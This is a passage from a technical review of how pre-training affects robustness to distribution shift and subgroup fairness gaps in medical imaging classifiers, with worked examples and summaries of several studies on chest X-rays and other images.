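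Out-of-support shifts bring unfamiliar inputs, while in-support shifts only change how often familiar inputs and labels occur together. For example, under an in-support shift, a model trained mostly on indoor cats and outdoor dogs may do badly where most cats are outdoors. In radiology, switching to a scanner that produced none of the training images would be an out-of-support shift. A change in the share of bedside X-rays would be in-support if the training data included both bedside and upright images.

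### Why starting weights matter only for unfamiliar inputs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on the training data. Pre-training affects this process only by setting the starting weights.

The theorem has two conditions. There must be at least one direction in which the training inputs never vary from zero. The penalty must also have a minimum, which it lacks if some set of weights separates sick from healthy patients perfectly. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then ends at

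final weights = w* + the part of the starting weights that lies in the directions where the training inputs are always zero,

where w* depends only on the training data. The proof rests on the fact that each training patient changes the weights by a multiple of that patient's own inputs. If an input is zero for every patient, its weight never moves. In the remaining directions, the penalty is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any start.

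Suppose a model has two inputs. The first is the X-ray view, coded +1 for bedside and −1 for upright. The second is a scanner signature, a trace that some machines leave in the image. At hospital A, 80% of patients with bedside images and 20% of those with upright images have the disease, and the scanner signature is 0 in every image.

Each training step changes the view's weight in proportion to 0.8 − p, where p is the risk the model currently predicts for bedside images. A weight that starts at 0 gives p = 0.5 and rises, while one that starts at 3 gives p ≈ 0.95 and falls. Both settle at ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where p is 0.8. The signature's weight keeps its starting value because its input is 0 in every training image.

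Suppose one model's signature weight starts at 0.7 and another's starts at 0. For an upright image from a new scanner with a signature of 2, the first model's total is −1.39 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.01, a predicted risk of 0.50. The second model's total is −1.39, a predicted risk of 0.20, which is correct if the scanner has no link to the disease.

The last row of the table describes a different hospital with the same scanner as hospital A. Half of its patients are sick, whichever view the staff use.

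| Image | True risk | Prediction, start at 0.7 | Prediction, start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, hospital A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bedside, hospital A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Upright, new scanner | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Bedside, view unrelated to disease | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both models overstate the risk for bedside images at this last hospital, and no other starting weights would have changed that.

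The same distinction applies to subgroup gaps. Suppose a hospital flags every patient with a predicted risk above 0.40. If it images all patients upright and uses the new scanner for 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, the model that started at 0.7 flags 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, while the model that started at 0 treats the groups alike. If it instead uses the old scanner for everyone and the bedside view for 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, both models flag 20% and 60%. When the view is unrelated to disease, pre-training cannot remove this second gap.

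The theorem does not guarantee that pre-trained starting weights are better than random ones. A pre-training collection with many scanners, none of them linked to disease, would probably produce a signature weight near 0. But if the contributing hospitals had used this scanner mainly for very sick patients, pre-training could produce the weight of 0.7. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a similar case from Salman and colleagues, who pre-trained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network was highly sensitive to tennis balls, a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not.

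### Tests on photographs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks using effective robustness. For networks trained from scratch, accuracy on the original data tends to predict accuracy on shifted data. Effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which another network's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds this prediction. If networks trained from scratch that reach 75% on the original data reach 60% on the shifted data, a pre-trained network that reaches 75% and 68%, respectively, has an effective robustness of 8 points.

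Effective robustness is how much a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on the original data would predict. A pre-trained network with no effective robustness can still be more accurate on both datasets than one trained from scratch.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. They trained one network from scratch for each change and fine-tuned two pre-trained networks of the same design: CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and AugReg.

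| Change | Training images | Test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness of pre-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | Half the classes are rare | The rare and common classes swap | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
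| Flip | Normal photographs | Photographs upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the bias, the results for the two in-support shifts changed little, except that pre-training provided some robustness when 90% of training images had the tint of their class. They suggest that images with a random tint were then so rare in training that the shift was close to out-of-support.

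They also compared 55 pre-trained models with 78 trained from scratch on existing test collections. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs that closely resembles the original, no pre-trained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. The largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. On a collection of sketches, however, some pre-trained models were much more robust than the trend predicted.

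The researchers then used a classifier to pick out the sketches that could pass for ImageNet photographs. Pre-training helped much less on these than on the other sketches, as the theory predicts. But the classifier picked out only 162 of about 50,900 sketches, so the four controlled changes are better evidence.

### Adding a remedy for bias

If pre-training does not correct bias, developers can combine it with a method that does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained networks on satellite images from 2002 to 2012, tested them on images from 2016 and 2017, and measured accuracy in the region where they performed worst. Pre-training improved this accuracy, as did refitting the final layer with equal weight for every region, and using both improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, which suggests that they address different problems.

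A second experiment used photographs of celebrities, in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A network that learns hair colour from these photographs can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole collection gave very little effective robustness. The researchers then made a set of only 64 pictures, all of women. Half were originals and half were copies with the hair edited from blond to dark or the reverse, so the two classes differed mainly in hair colour.

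Fine-tuning the pre-trained network on these 64 pictures made it accurate both overall and for the worst-served group. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but they were much less accurate, even with many more pictures. The pre-trained network also generalized better to men, who did not appear in the fine-tuning set.

A medical version would be a small set of X-rays in which the disease is unrelated to the view, the hospital, any tubes and the patient's group. It would be harder to build than the hair-colour set. CLIP started this experiment as a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it already represented hair colour well, but an encoder might represent a rare disease much less well. Editing a disease out of an X-ray is also harder than recolouring hair, as the example of the chest drain showed. The scores would need a correction for prevalence,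 and the labels would have to be correct.

### What to expect from each type of shift

None of these experiments used medical images. The table below is therefore an inference from the theorem and the tests on photographs.

| Difference at the new hospital | Type of shift | Expected benefit of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner or protocol absent from the training data | Out-of-support | Possible, if the pre-training images varied in similar ways |
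| A different mix of familiar scanners | In-support | Little |
| Patients of a kind absent from the training data, such as children | Out-of-support | Possible, if the pre-training images included them |
| Different proportions of familiar patients | In-support | Little |
| A disease that is more or less common | In-support | Little, and the scores need a prevalence correction |
| Different labelling habits | Usually in-support | Little, and some images need new labels |
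| A disease that looks different in the body | Either | Possible for a new appearance, but little if a familiar appearance now has a different meaning |
| A site shortcut, such as a film marker, that no longer goes with the disease | In-support | Little, unless the training data contain almost no exceptions to the shortcut |

Most moves between hospitals involve several of the shifts in the table. Pre-training might then correct the errors caused by a new scanner but not those caused by different labels. Whether the subgroup gap narrows would depend on which groups each type of error affected, and the gap could widen if the two types had partly cancelled out.

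Abdelsamea and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their review. When only the images change (covariate shift), they think transfer learning often works because images from different hospitals share low-level structure. They argue that self-supervised learning, which is pre-training without diagnostic labels, makes it more effective because the encoder learns features that are less sensitive to changes in the images. When prevalence changes, they think transfer learning needs a separate correction. If the same image would be labeled differently at the new hospital, they expect standard transfer learning to fail.

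Cohen-Wang and colleagues, however, describe covariate shift as typically in-support, meaning that the new images fall within the range of the training data, which would leave little for pre-training to correct. The two groups disagree mostly because they consider different examples. The definition of covariate shift does not specify whether the new images resemble the old ones, so it covers both a new scanner and a change in the patients' ages. Abdelsamea and colleagues mainly consider scanners and protocols, and both groups agree that pre-training can help with a scanner absent from the training data. The ImageNet experiments give more reason to doubt that it helps with a different mix of familiar patients.

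### When unlabelled images carry information about the label

Self-supervised encoders learn from images without diagnoses. Castro and colleagues give a causal reason why such images may help with some tasks and not others. Their argument concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Applying it to pre-training extends it beyond that setting, but both methods depend on how much information the images alone contain about the label.

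Suppose a disease enlarges an organ, which measures around 10 mm in healthy patients and 16 mm in sick ones. Measurements from thousands of unlabelled scans would form two clusters, with few patients near 13 mm. A handful of biopsies would then be enough to show which cluster contains the sick patients. This works because the task is anticausal, meaning that the disease causes changes in the image, so the distribution of images carries information about the disease.

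If a radiologist labels anything above 14 mm as "enlarged", the image causes the label. Unlabelled scans show which sizes are common, but not which cutoff the radiologist uses. Castro and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces its effect. Under this assumption, unlabelled images cannot help a model learn how the radiologist assigns labels.

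They add that even in a causal task, unlabelled images can make an imperfect model less variable and may reduce the number of labels it needs. They conjecture that anticausal tasks are more suitable in practice, but in 2020 they knew of no systematic comparison in medical imaging. They also note that unlabelled images can do harm if the disease is more or less common in them than in the labelled images.

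Chest X-ray labels extracted from reports fall between these two cases. To the extent that the labels copy the radiologist's reading of the image, unlabelled images may supply useful features, but a model cannot learn from them how radiologists at another hospital describe a doubtful shadow. This is a separate reason to expect pre-training to help little with annotation shift.

### Shortcuts with almost no exceptions

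The two types of shift are less distinct than their names suggest. Suppose the visible sign of a disease and a treatment tube always occur together at hospital A, and each is coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. If 80% of patients with both have the disease label, as do 20% of patients with neither, the training data determine only the sum of the two logistic regression weights, which is 1.39.

A model whose weights both start at 0 splits this sum evenly, giving each 0.69. A model that starts with a weight of 1 on the sign and 0 on the tube ends with weights of 1.19 and 0.19. For a patient who still has the tube after the sign has gone, the first model predicts a risk of 0.50 and the second predicts 0.27.

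Pre-training helps here because no patient in the training data had a tube without the sign. With enough such patients, both weights have a single best value and the starting weights no longer matter. With only a few, gradient descent approaches that value slowly, and training may stop before reaching it. This fits the result for the 90% tint. Pre-training may therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut that almost always holds in the training data, even though it did not help with the weaker shortcut.

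### Deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, and pre-training can also affect how they learn. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a simple two-layer network in which the effective weight on each input is a product of weights from both layers. They assume that fine-tuning fits the training data exactly and ask which of the many exact fits it produces.

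The answer depends on the scale of the weights before pre-training and on how developers reset the final layer before fine-tuning. In one extreme case, fine-tuning selects the fit with the smallest value of

Σ β² / |b|,

where β is an input's effective weight after fine-tuning and b is its weight after pre-training. Inputs that were important in pre-training are therefore cheap to use again. If the sign and the tube always occur together and pre-training gave the sign three times the tube's weight, fine-tuning divides the effect between them in the ratio 3 to 1. In other extreme cases, for instance if the weights were very large before pre-training, the selected fit does not depend on pre-training at all.

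Anguita and colleagues draw the fine-tuning and test data from the same distribution, yet pre-training can still reduce the error. The network has fewer training examples than input features, so even an ordinary new patient differs from the training patients in some direction where the data don't determine the network's output. Pre-training may therefore help a hospital with few labelled images, even for familiar kinds of patient. The theory does not show that pre-training can remove a bias that the training data clearly contain, since all the solutions it compares fit those data exactly.

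In a test on a larger network, Anguita and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Larger initial weights throughout the network worsened results after fine-tuning, while smaller initial weights in the early layers generally improved them. Two teams could therefore pre-train on the same images and reach different conclusions about the value of pre-training because they initialised their networks differently.

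### Frozen features and light fine-tuning

The theorem describes training that continues until the penalty reaches its minimum. If developers stop earlier, the model stays closer to its starting weights. In the first example, if the view's weight starts at 0 and training stops when it reaches 0.7, the model predicts a risk of 0.67 for bedside images instead of 0.80. This is closer to the true 0.50 at the hospital where view and disease are unrelated, but worse at hospital A. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw the same trade-off with the spurious tint, where low learning rates and short training left CLIP more robust but usually less accurate on both the original and the shifted images.

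Models with only the final layer fine-tuned, or with no fine-tuning at all, are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, though usually less accurate on the original data. Combining a fine-tuned model with one never trained on the clinical labels can help even when those labels are biased, because the second model has not learned the bias.

However, a classifier trained on frozen features usually has a penalty on large weights, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows that this penalty favours features that vary widely in the encoder's output. Suppose a change of view moves one feature by 5 units, while a disease sign moves another by 1 unit. To have the same effect on the score, the weight on the disease feature must be five times as large, which makes a squared penalty on it 25 times as large. If view and disease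 mostly agree in the training data, the classifier will tend to rely on the view. This example is plausible because Alloula and colleagues found that the features of radiology foundation models separated X-ray views more than demographic groups.

Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance, which removes the preference. It raised accuracy in the worst-served group by 13.5 percentage points on bird photographs where the background usually matches the type of bird. It also helped with the celebrity photographs, but made no significant difference in a language task. Holstege and colleagues had first fine-tuned the encoders on each task, so these results do not come from unmodified foundation models.

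The choice should matter most when a hospital has few labelled images. If there is no penalty and no classifier separates the training data perfectly, the weights adjust to compensate for rescaled features, so the predictions stay the same. With 768 features and tens of thousands of X-rays, a light penalty has little effect. With a few hundred X-rays, a classifier can often separate the sick from the healthy perfectly, and Holstege and colleagues show that gradient descent then favours the widely varying features even without a penalty.

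Whitening also relies on the most prominent features being the misleading ones. A large pleural effusion is prominent on a chest X-ray too, and whitening would reduce its advantage over irrelevant details just as it reduces the view's advantage.

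## Experiments that vary the pre-training

To measure how pre-training affects a subgroup gap, researchers change only the encoder's pre-training and keep the clinical task, labels and test patients the same. The theorem on starting weights suggests that this choice should matter most where the clinical data are scarce or do not settle a question. Experiments on medical images have given mixed results. One team has estimated how large a gap chance alone would produce, and its estimate casts doubt on several of the smaller differences others have reported.

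### Pre-training on X-rays or on photographs

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, fine-tuned six encoders to detect 14 findings in CheXpert X-rays. Three encoders were pre-trained on photographs and three on chest X-rays. Four share one network design and form two matched pairs, one with masked-image pre-training and one with contrastive pre-training. The last two share a different design but differ in both pre-training method and images. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned on 76,205 images and tested on 38,240 from other patients. They resampled the test images so that racial groups were equally large and each disease was equally common in every group. They measured a ranking gap, given here in points of 0.01 AUROC.

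Pre-training on X-rays gave a higher AUROC than pre-training on photographs, but larger gaps between the sexes and between races in all three pairs. Masked-image pre-training on X-rays gave a larger race gap than training from scratch. Encoders pre-trained on X-rays ranked White and Asian patients better than average, while those pre-trained on photographs ranked Black patients, who make up 7% of CheXpert, better than average.

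Khan and colleagues also combined the three models of each kind. The combination pre-trained on photographs had an AUROC of 80.4, with a sex gap of 0.78 points and a race gap of 2.94. The combination pre-trained on X-rays had an AUROC of 81.6, with a sex gap of 1.39 points and a race gap of 3.12. The gaps were wider with X-rays, but this does not mean that any group did worse. If the overall AUROC is roughly the mean of the groups' AUROCs, the sex with the lower AUROC had about 80.0 with photographs and 80.9 with X-rays. On the same assumption, the lowest of the three racial groups is between a third and two thirds of the gap below the mean, so it had at most 79.4 with photographs and at least 79.5 with X-rays.

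They then varied the amount of masked-image pre-training on X-rays.

| X-rays used for pre-training | AUROC | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 79.97 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
| CheXpert | 80.98 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| NIH and CheXpert | 81.38 | 1.29 | 2.82 |

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the fall in the race gap came from replacing NIH images with CheXpert images, which come from the same hospital as the clinical task. They conclude that more pre-training data makes a model fairer, but adding the NIH images to CheXpert narrowed the race gap by only 0.03 points, and pre-training on all of CheXpert instead of 30% of it narrowed the gap by 0.01. Longer pre-training had a larger effect, with the gap falling from 3.56 points after 200 passes through the data to 3.03 after 800.

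To separate the effect of pre-training from that of fine-tuning, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on a smaller set with equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients. Every pre-trained model now had a smaller race gap than the network trained from scratch. The encoders pre-trained on photographs still had smaller gaps than the X-ray encoders in most comparisons, which Khan and colleagues attribute to bias left over from pre-training. They also fine-tuned the photograph encoders for up to twice as many passes as the X-ray encoders, which could also have contributed. They do not report uncertainty for any of these gaps.

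For other types of image, pre-training also narrowed some subgroup gaps and widened others. *FairTune* (2023) compares training from scratch with starting from ImageNet weights. On skin photographs, the AUROC gap between skin types was 1.6 points when training from scratch, 4.6 after full fine-tuning and 7.8 with frozen features. In another comparison, the sex gap fell from 4.8 points to 2.9 with fine-tuning and 2.5 with frozen features. One age gap rose from 4.6 to 25.4 points after fine-tuning, probably more because of the number of patients in one age group than because of the starting weights.

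### Planting a shortcut and then reversing it

Pre-training on photographs looks like the worse choice in an experiment from *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares models pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with models pre-trained on RadImageNet, a medical collection that includes CT, MRI and ultrasound images but no X-rays. One task was to detect lung masses on CT slices. The researchers added a small tag to some of the positive training images and none of the negative ones. In the reversed test set, they put the tag on every negative image instead. A model that treats the tag as a sign of disease then ranks healthy images above sick ones, and its AUROC falls below 0.5.

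On ordinary test images, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and RadImageNet did about equally well. On the reversed CT images, the AUROC of the ImageNet networks fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the share of tagged positives rose. With RadImageNet it fell to 0.22, which is still worse than chance. The difference was clearer when the planted clue was smoothing too slight to see. The AUROC then fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet.

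Juodelyte and colleagues found the same tendency on chest X-rays for the tag, smoothing and the patient's sex. For sex, they drew 400 NIH X-rays so that women were over-represented among patients with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. When they reversed this link, networks pre-trained on RadImageNet had an AUROC about 0.12 higher than the others. The exception was added noise, which networks with either pre-training relied on heavily in X-rays, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. On CT, the RadImageNet networks were again more robust to noise.

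Training from scratch did not make the networks robust to shortcuts. Randomly initialised networks seemed unaffected by the shortcuts on X-rays only because they tended to classify every image as negative. On the CT task, which had equal numbers of positive and negative images, their AUROC fell about as much as that of networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

One possible explanation is that pre-training affects which level of detail a network learns first. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports that networks pre-trained on RadImageNet give low priority to high frequencies, meaning fine texture, where smoothing and similar clues leave traces. In tests of this explanation, a network pre-trained on RadImageNet images with boosted fine detail picked up the shortcut, while one pre-trained on filtered ImageNet images was at least as robust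 as one pre-trained on the original RadImageNet. If this is right, the subject of the pre-training images matters less than their texture.

### Why the two results are compatible

A ranking gap compares AUROCs calculated separately within each group, so it can miss a model that uses the group itself as a shortcut. Suppose the model in the earlier example with normally distributed scores has also learned to add 1 to every woman's score. The AUROC is still 0.88 within each sex, so the ranking gap is zero. In a reversed test where all the healthy patients are women and all the sick ones are men, the AUROC falls to 0.68. At the shared threshold of 0.84, the false positive rate is 20% for men and 56% for women. An encoder could therefore do well on the measure of Khan and colleagues and badly on that of Juodelyte and colleagues.

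"Medical pre-training" also differs between the studies. The X-ray encoders that Khan and colleagues tested had all been pre-trained on CheXpert images, which have the same racial imbalance as the fine-tuning data. RadImageNet contains no chest X-rays, so it could not have passed on a racial imbalance in chest X-rays.

The studies also differ in the amount of clinical data. Juodelyte and colleagues fine-tuned on 248 to 500 images, and no negative training image had the planted tag, smoothing or noise. The clue therefore never appeared without the disease in training, a case in which the theorem allows starting weights to matter. Khan and colleagues used more than 76,000 X-rays, which left much less for the starting weights to determine. Neither team tested its models on a naturally occurring difference between hospitals.

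### Balancing the pre-training images

If imbalanced images cause a gap, developers might try to balance the pre-training set. Few collections have enough patients from every group, so Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated synthetic X-rays. They trained an image generator on about 68,000 Boston X-rays, each paired with text giving the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. For each report, they requested an X-ray for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and discarded images that did not match the requested patient. They trained a network from random weights on the remaining 565,154 images, then fine-tuned it on about 66,000 real X-rays from Boston. They fine-tuned the comparison network on the same real X-rays, starting from ImageNet weights.

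Pre-training on synthetic data raised the AUROC on all five test sets, by 0.026 to 0.065. The table shows the gaps between groups defined by race and sex or by age and sex. Its last two columns give the gap in missed illness, measured by the false positive rate for "no finding".

| Test data and groups | Ranking gap, ImageNet | Ranking gap, synthetic | Missed-illness gap, ImageNet | Missed-illness gap, synthetic |
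|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, race and sex | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| CheXpert, race and sex | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age and sex | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| CheXpert, age and sex | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH, age and sex | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| PadChest, age and sex | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The missed-illness gap, a threshold gap, narrowed in all six rows. For the age groups in CheXpert and PadChest, the 95% intervals before and after do not overlap. The ranking gap changed less consistently, and its intervals overlap in every row. Moroianu and colleagues compared pre-training on balanced synthetic X-rays with pre-training on photographs, but did not test an unbalanced synthetic set of the same size, so the improvement may come from pre-training on X-rays rather than from the balance.

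Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, made that comparison for detecting COVID-19 on chest CT slices. One synthetic set had 2,000 slices for each combination of sex, age band (five in total) and diagnosis, 40,000 in all. The other had 58,499 slices and the same mix of patients as the real training data. After pre-training on either set, they fine-tuned on between 1% and 100% of the real slices. They scored performance in each of ten sex and age groups with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision at the threshold is right and 0 if the decisions are no better than chance.

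A network trained on all the real slices scored 0.78 on average across the groups and 0.17 in the worst one. With balanced pre-training and only 585 real slices, the average was 0.83 and the worst group scored 0.52. Pre-training on the unbalanced set gave scores about 0.12 lower than pre-training on the balanced set, and lower than training on real data alone, no matter how many real slices were used afterwards. The balanced set was the smaller of the two, so its size cannot explain the advantage.

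The saving in real data is smaller than it looks, because Ibrahim and colleagues had trained the image generator on 62,829 real slices from other patients. They also fine-tuned for only 15 passes, at a tenth of the pre-training learning rate, which keeps a network close to its starting weights. The effect of balance might be weaker after longer fine-tuning. The coefficient also depends on the threshold, so the experiment does not show whether ranking improved within the worst group.

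Two retinal encoders provide a larger but less controlled test. *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models* (Zhou, 2025) describes training them identically, one on 904,170 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the other on the same number from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. The later *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* reports that both did well on data very different from their own. The choice of cohort produced fairness gaps between age groups but had minimal impact by sex and ethnicity. The cohorts differ in patients, cameras and reasons for taking the photographs, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference produced the age gaps.

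### How large a gap chance produces

Most of these experiments do not estimate how much of a gap is due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate this for every model they test by resampling patients.

They first measure the gap on the full test set. Then they draw a random sample of patients of the same size from the test set, with replacement, and measure each group again. They subtract each group's value on the full test set from its new value, which leaves the change due to chance. The largest change minus the smallest is the gap due to chance. They repeat the resampling 1,000 times. The average of these gaps is the gap expected by chance, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the chance gap is at least as large as the gap measured on the full test set.

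Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.84 in group A and 0.80 in group B, a gap of 0.04. In one resample the values are 0.83 and 0.82, so chance has changed the gap by 0.03. If the gap changes by at least 0.04 in 120 of the 1,000 resamples, the p-value is (1 + 120)/(1 + 1,000), or 0.12, and the observed gap could easily be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues then correct the p-values for the number of models they test.

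Keeping each patient's images together when resampling matters because X-rays of the same person resemble each other, and the Boston test set has about four images per patient. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. About 5% of the tests of the false positive rate should then have had a p-value below 0.05. The share was 5.2% when they resampled patients and 52% when they treated every image as independent. For AUROC, the shares were 6.2% and 13.3%. A study that treats images as independent can therefore report a significant gap in false positive rate when there is none.

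### Race gaps within a hospital and across hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues applied the test to 133 models built on 13 public encoders. Each model is a logistic regression that detects one finding from frozen features, with the same threshold for all patients. Of the 133, 117 detect one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, and the other 16 detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma. The table gives the median race gaps across the chest X-ray models.

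| | Both hospitals pooled | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC gap | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive gap | 0.210 | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| False positive gap expected by chance | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Models with a significant false positive gap | 117 | 107 | 54 |

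Within each hospital, no model had a significant race gap in ranking. But in Boston, the median gap in false alarms between the groups with the most and the fewest was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at Stanford it was 6.

Pooling can create a race gap where neither hospital has one. Three quarters of the Black patients in the test set came from Boston, and a similar share of the Asian patients came from Stanford. If a model ranks patients better at one of the hospitals, the group with more patients there will have a higher pooled AUROC. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each hospital separately. Pooling also makes the significance test more sensitive by adding patients. The median AUROC gap was practically the same in the pooled data as in Boston alone, while the gap expected by chance was smaller. Some of the 40 significant results may therefore reflect real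 ranking gaps that neither hospital alone has enough patients to reveal.

The false positive gaps look like shifts in the scores, as in the invented table at the start of this report. In Boston, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, Hispanic or Latino patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the sick and the healthy are about 1.1 standard deviations apart in both groups. In that case, the models separate them about equally well, and the gaps come from using the same threshold for both groups.

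Differences in X-ray view and age explain only part of this. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups only among patients from the same hospital, with the same X-ray view and in the same age band, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant false positive gap.

The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly less well in some age groups than in others. Significant ranking gaps between the sexes appeared only in PadChest, in eight of 54 models. Seven of those detect cardiomegaly, and all seven ranked women more accurately than men. Gaps also appeared between patients with different types of insurance, but none was significant once Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age.

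### Changing the objective, the patients and the reports

To see whether pre-training could remove the race gaps, Lotfinia and colleagues pre-trained 22 encoders. Each started from DINOv3, a general image encoder, and was trained further on Boston X-rays. Some learned by contrastive pre-training, some from the labels for the 13 findings and some by matching X-rays with their reports. The team trained six encoders on 27,880 images, with equal numbers from five racial categories, instead of on all 180,300. For four others, it edited the reports, either removing words for sex, race and age or adding a sentence that stated them. A 23rd encoder was left untrained, with random weights. The team built 299 models from these 23 encoders.

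None of the 299 models had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital. The false positive gap, averaged over the two hospitals, hardly depended on the pre-training.

| Encoders | Models | Models with a significant false positive gap | Median false positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 117 | 114 | 0.092 |
| Pre-trained on all Boston images | 156 | 146 | 0.089 |
| Pre-trained on race-balanced images | 78 | 75 | 0.096 |
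| Pre-trained with demographic words removed | 26 | 25 | 0.092 |
| Pre-trained with demographic words added | 26 | 26 | 0.102 |
| Random weights | 13 | 13 | 0.093 |

An encoder with random weights has learned nothing from any image, yet it leads to a gap as large as the others, so learned features cannot be the gap's only source. The classifier, its training labels and the patients themselves could also contribute. For example, if a finding is more common in one group in the training data, that group's scores would rise whenever the features contain any information about group membership.

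Lotfinia and colleagues also compared pairs of pre-training runs on the same test patients from both hospitals, and found some real changes that the medians don't show. Switching from one pre-training objective to another significantly changed the race gap in false positives in 19 to 30 of 52 pairs, depending on the two objectives. The median change was 0.041, about three times the difference between repeated runs of the same objective. The objective of matching images with reports usually gave the smaller gap. Race-balanced data significantly changed the gap in only 15 of 78 pairs, widening it in seven and narrowing it in eight. Edited reports never changed it significantly.

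Pre-training by matching images with reports raised the overall AUROC by a median of 0.043 over contrastive pre-training and 0.048 over pre-training on labels. It also significantly raised the lowest AUROC among the racial groups in 36 and 40 of the 52 pairs, respectively. But the race gap in AUROC did not change significantly in any of the 364 paired comparisons.

The failure of race-balanced images is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' results because the two teams balanced different things. Ibrahim and colleagues equalised diagnosis along with sex and age, which removes any link between group and disease, and then changed the network only slightly. Lotfinia and colleagues equalised only the number of images per race, then fitted the classifier to as many as 100,000 ordinary, unbalanced images, which could have taught it the links between group and disease again.

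### Small differences in earlier experiments

For a typical finding in the Stanford test set, Lotfinia and colleagues expect a race gap of 3.3 AUROC points by chance, but the chance gap is smaller for common findings. Using the group sizes of an earlier study that divided CheXpert in the same way as Khan and colleagues, Lotfinia and colleagues calculate chance gaps of 0.9 points for pleural effusion and 1.7 for "no finding", before any allowance for repeated images. Khan and colleagues found race gaps of about three points, which may therefore be partly real, especially as an average over 14 findings should fluctuate less than a single finding does.

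The differences between pre-training methods are much harder to trust. More pre-training data narrowed the race gap by 0.27 points, and the combined X-ray and photograph models differed by 0.18. Such changes could be real, because the models scored the same patients and much of the sampling error cancels out. Only a paired test like the one Lotfinia and colleagues ran can check this, and Khan and colleagues report none. Repeated pre-training runs would also show how much the gap varies between runs.

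The direction of their result is somewhat stronger evidence than its size. Encoders pre-trained on photographs had the smaller gap in all three pairs, for both sex and race. If the six comparisons were independent and either direction were equally likely, all six would agree about 3% of the time. But they share test patients, so chance agreement is more likely than that. Pre-training on X-rays could plausibly widen the gaps slightly at Stanford, or not at all.

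Lotfinia and colleagues applied a simpler version of their test to nine published studies, using only the printed results and group sizes. At most one of 34 AUROC gaps between patient groups was statistically significant, and 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were. The test may have missed real AUROC gaps because many of the groups were small. In simulations where one group's true AUROC was 0.10 lower, the stricter form of the test detected the difference only 37% of the time in the median setting.

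### How far the null result reaches

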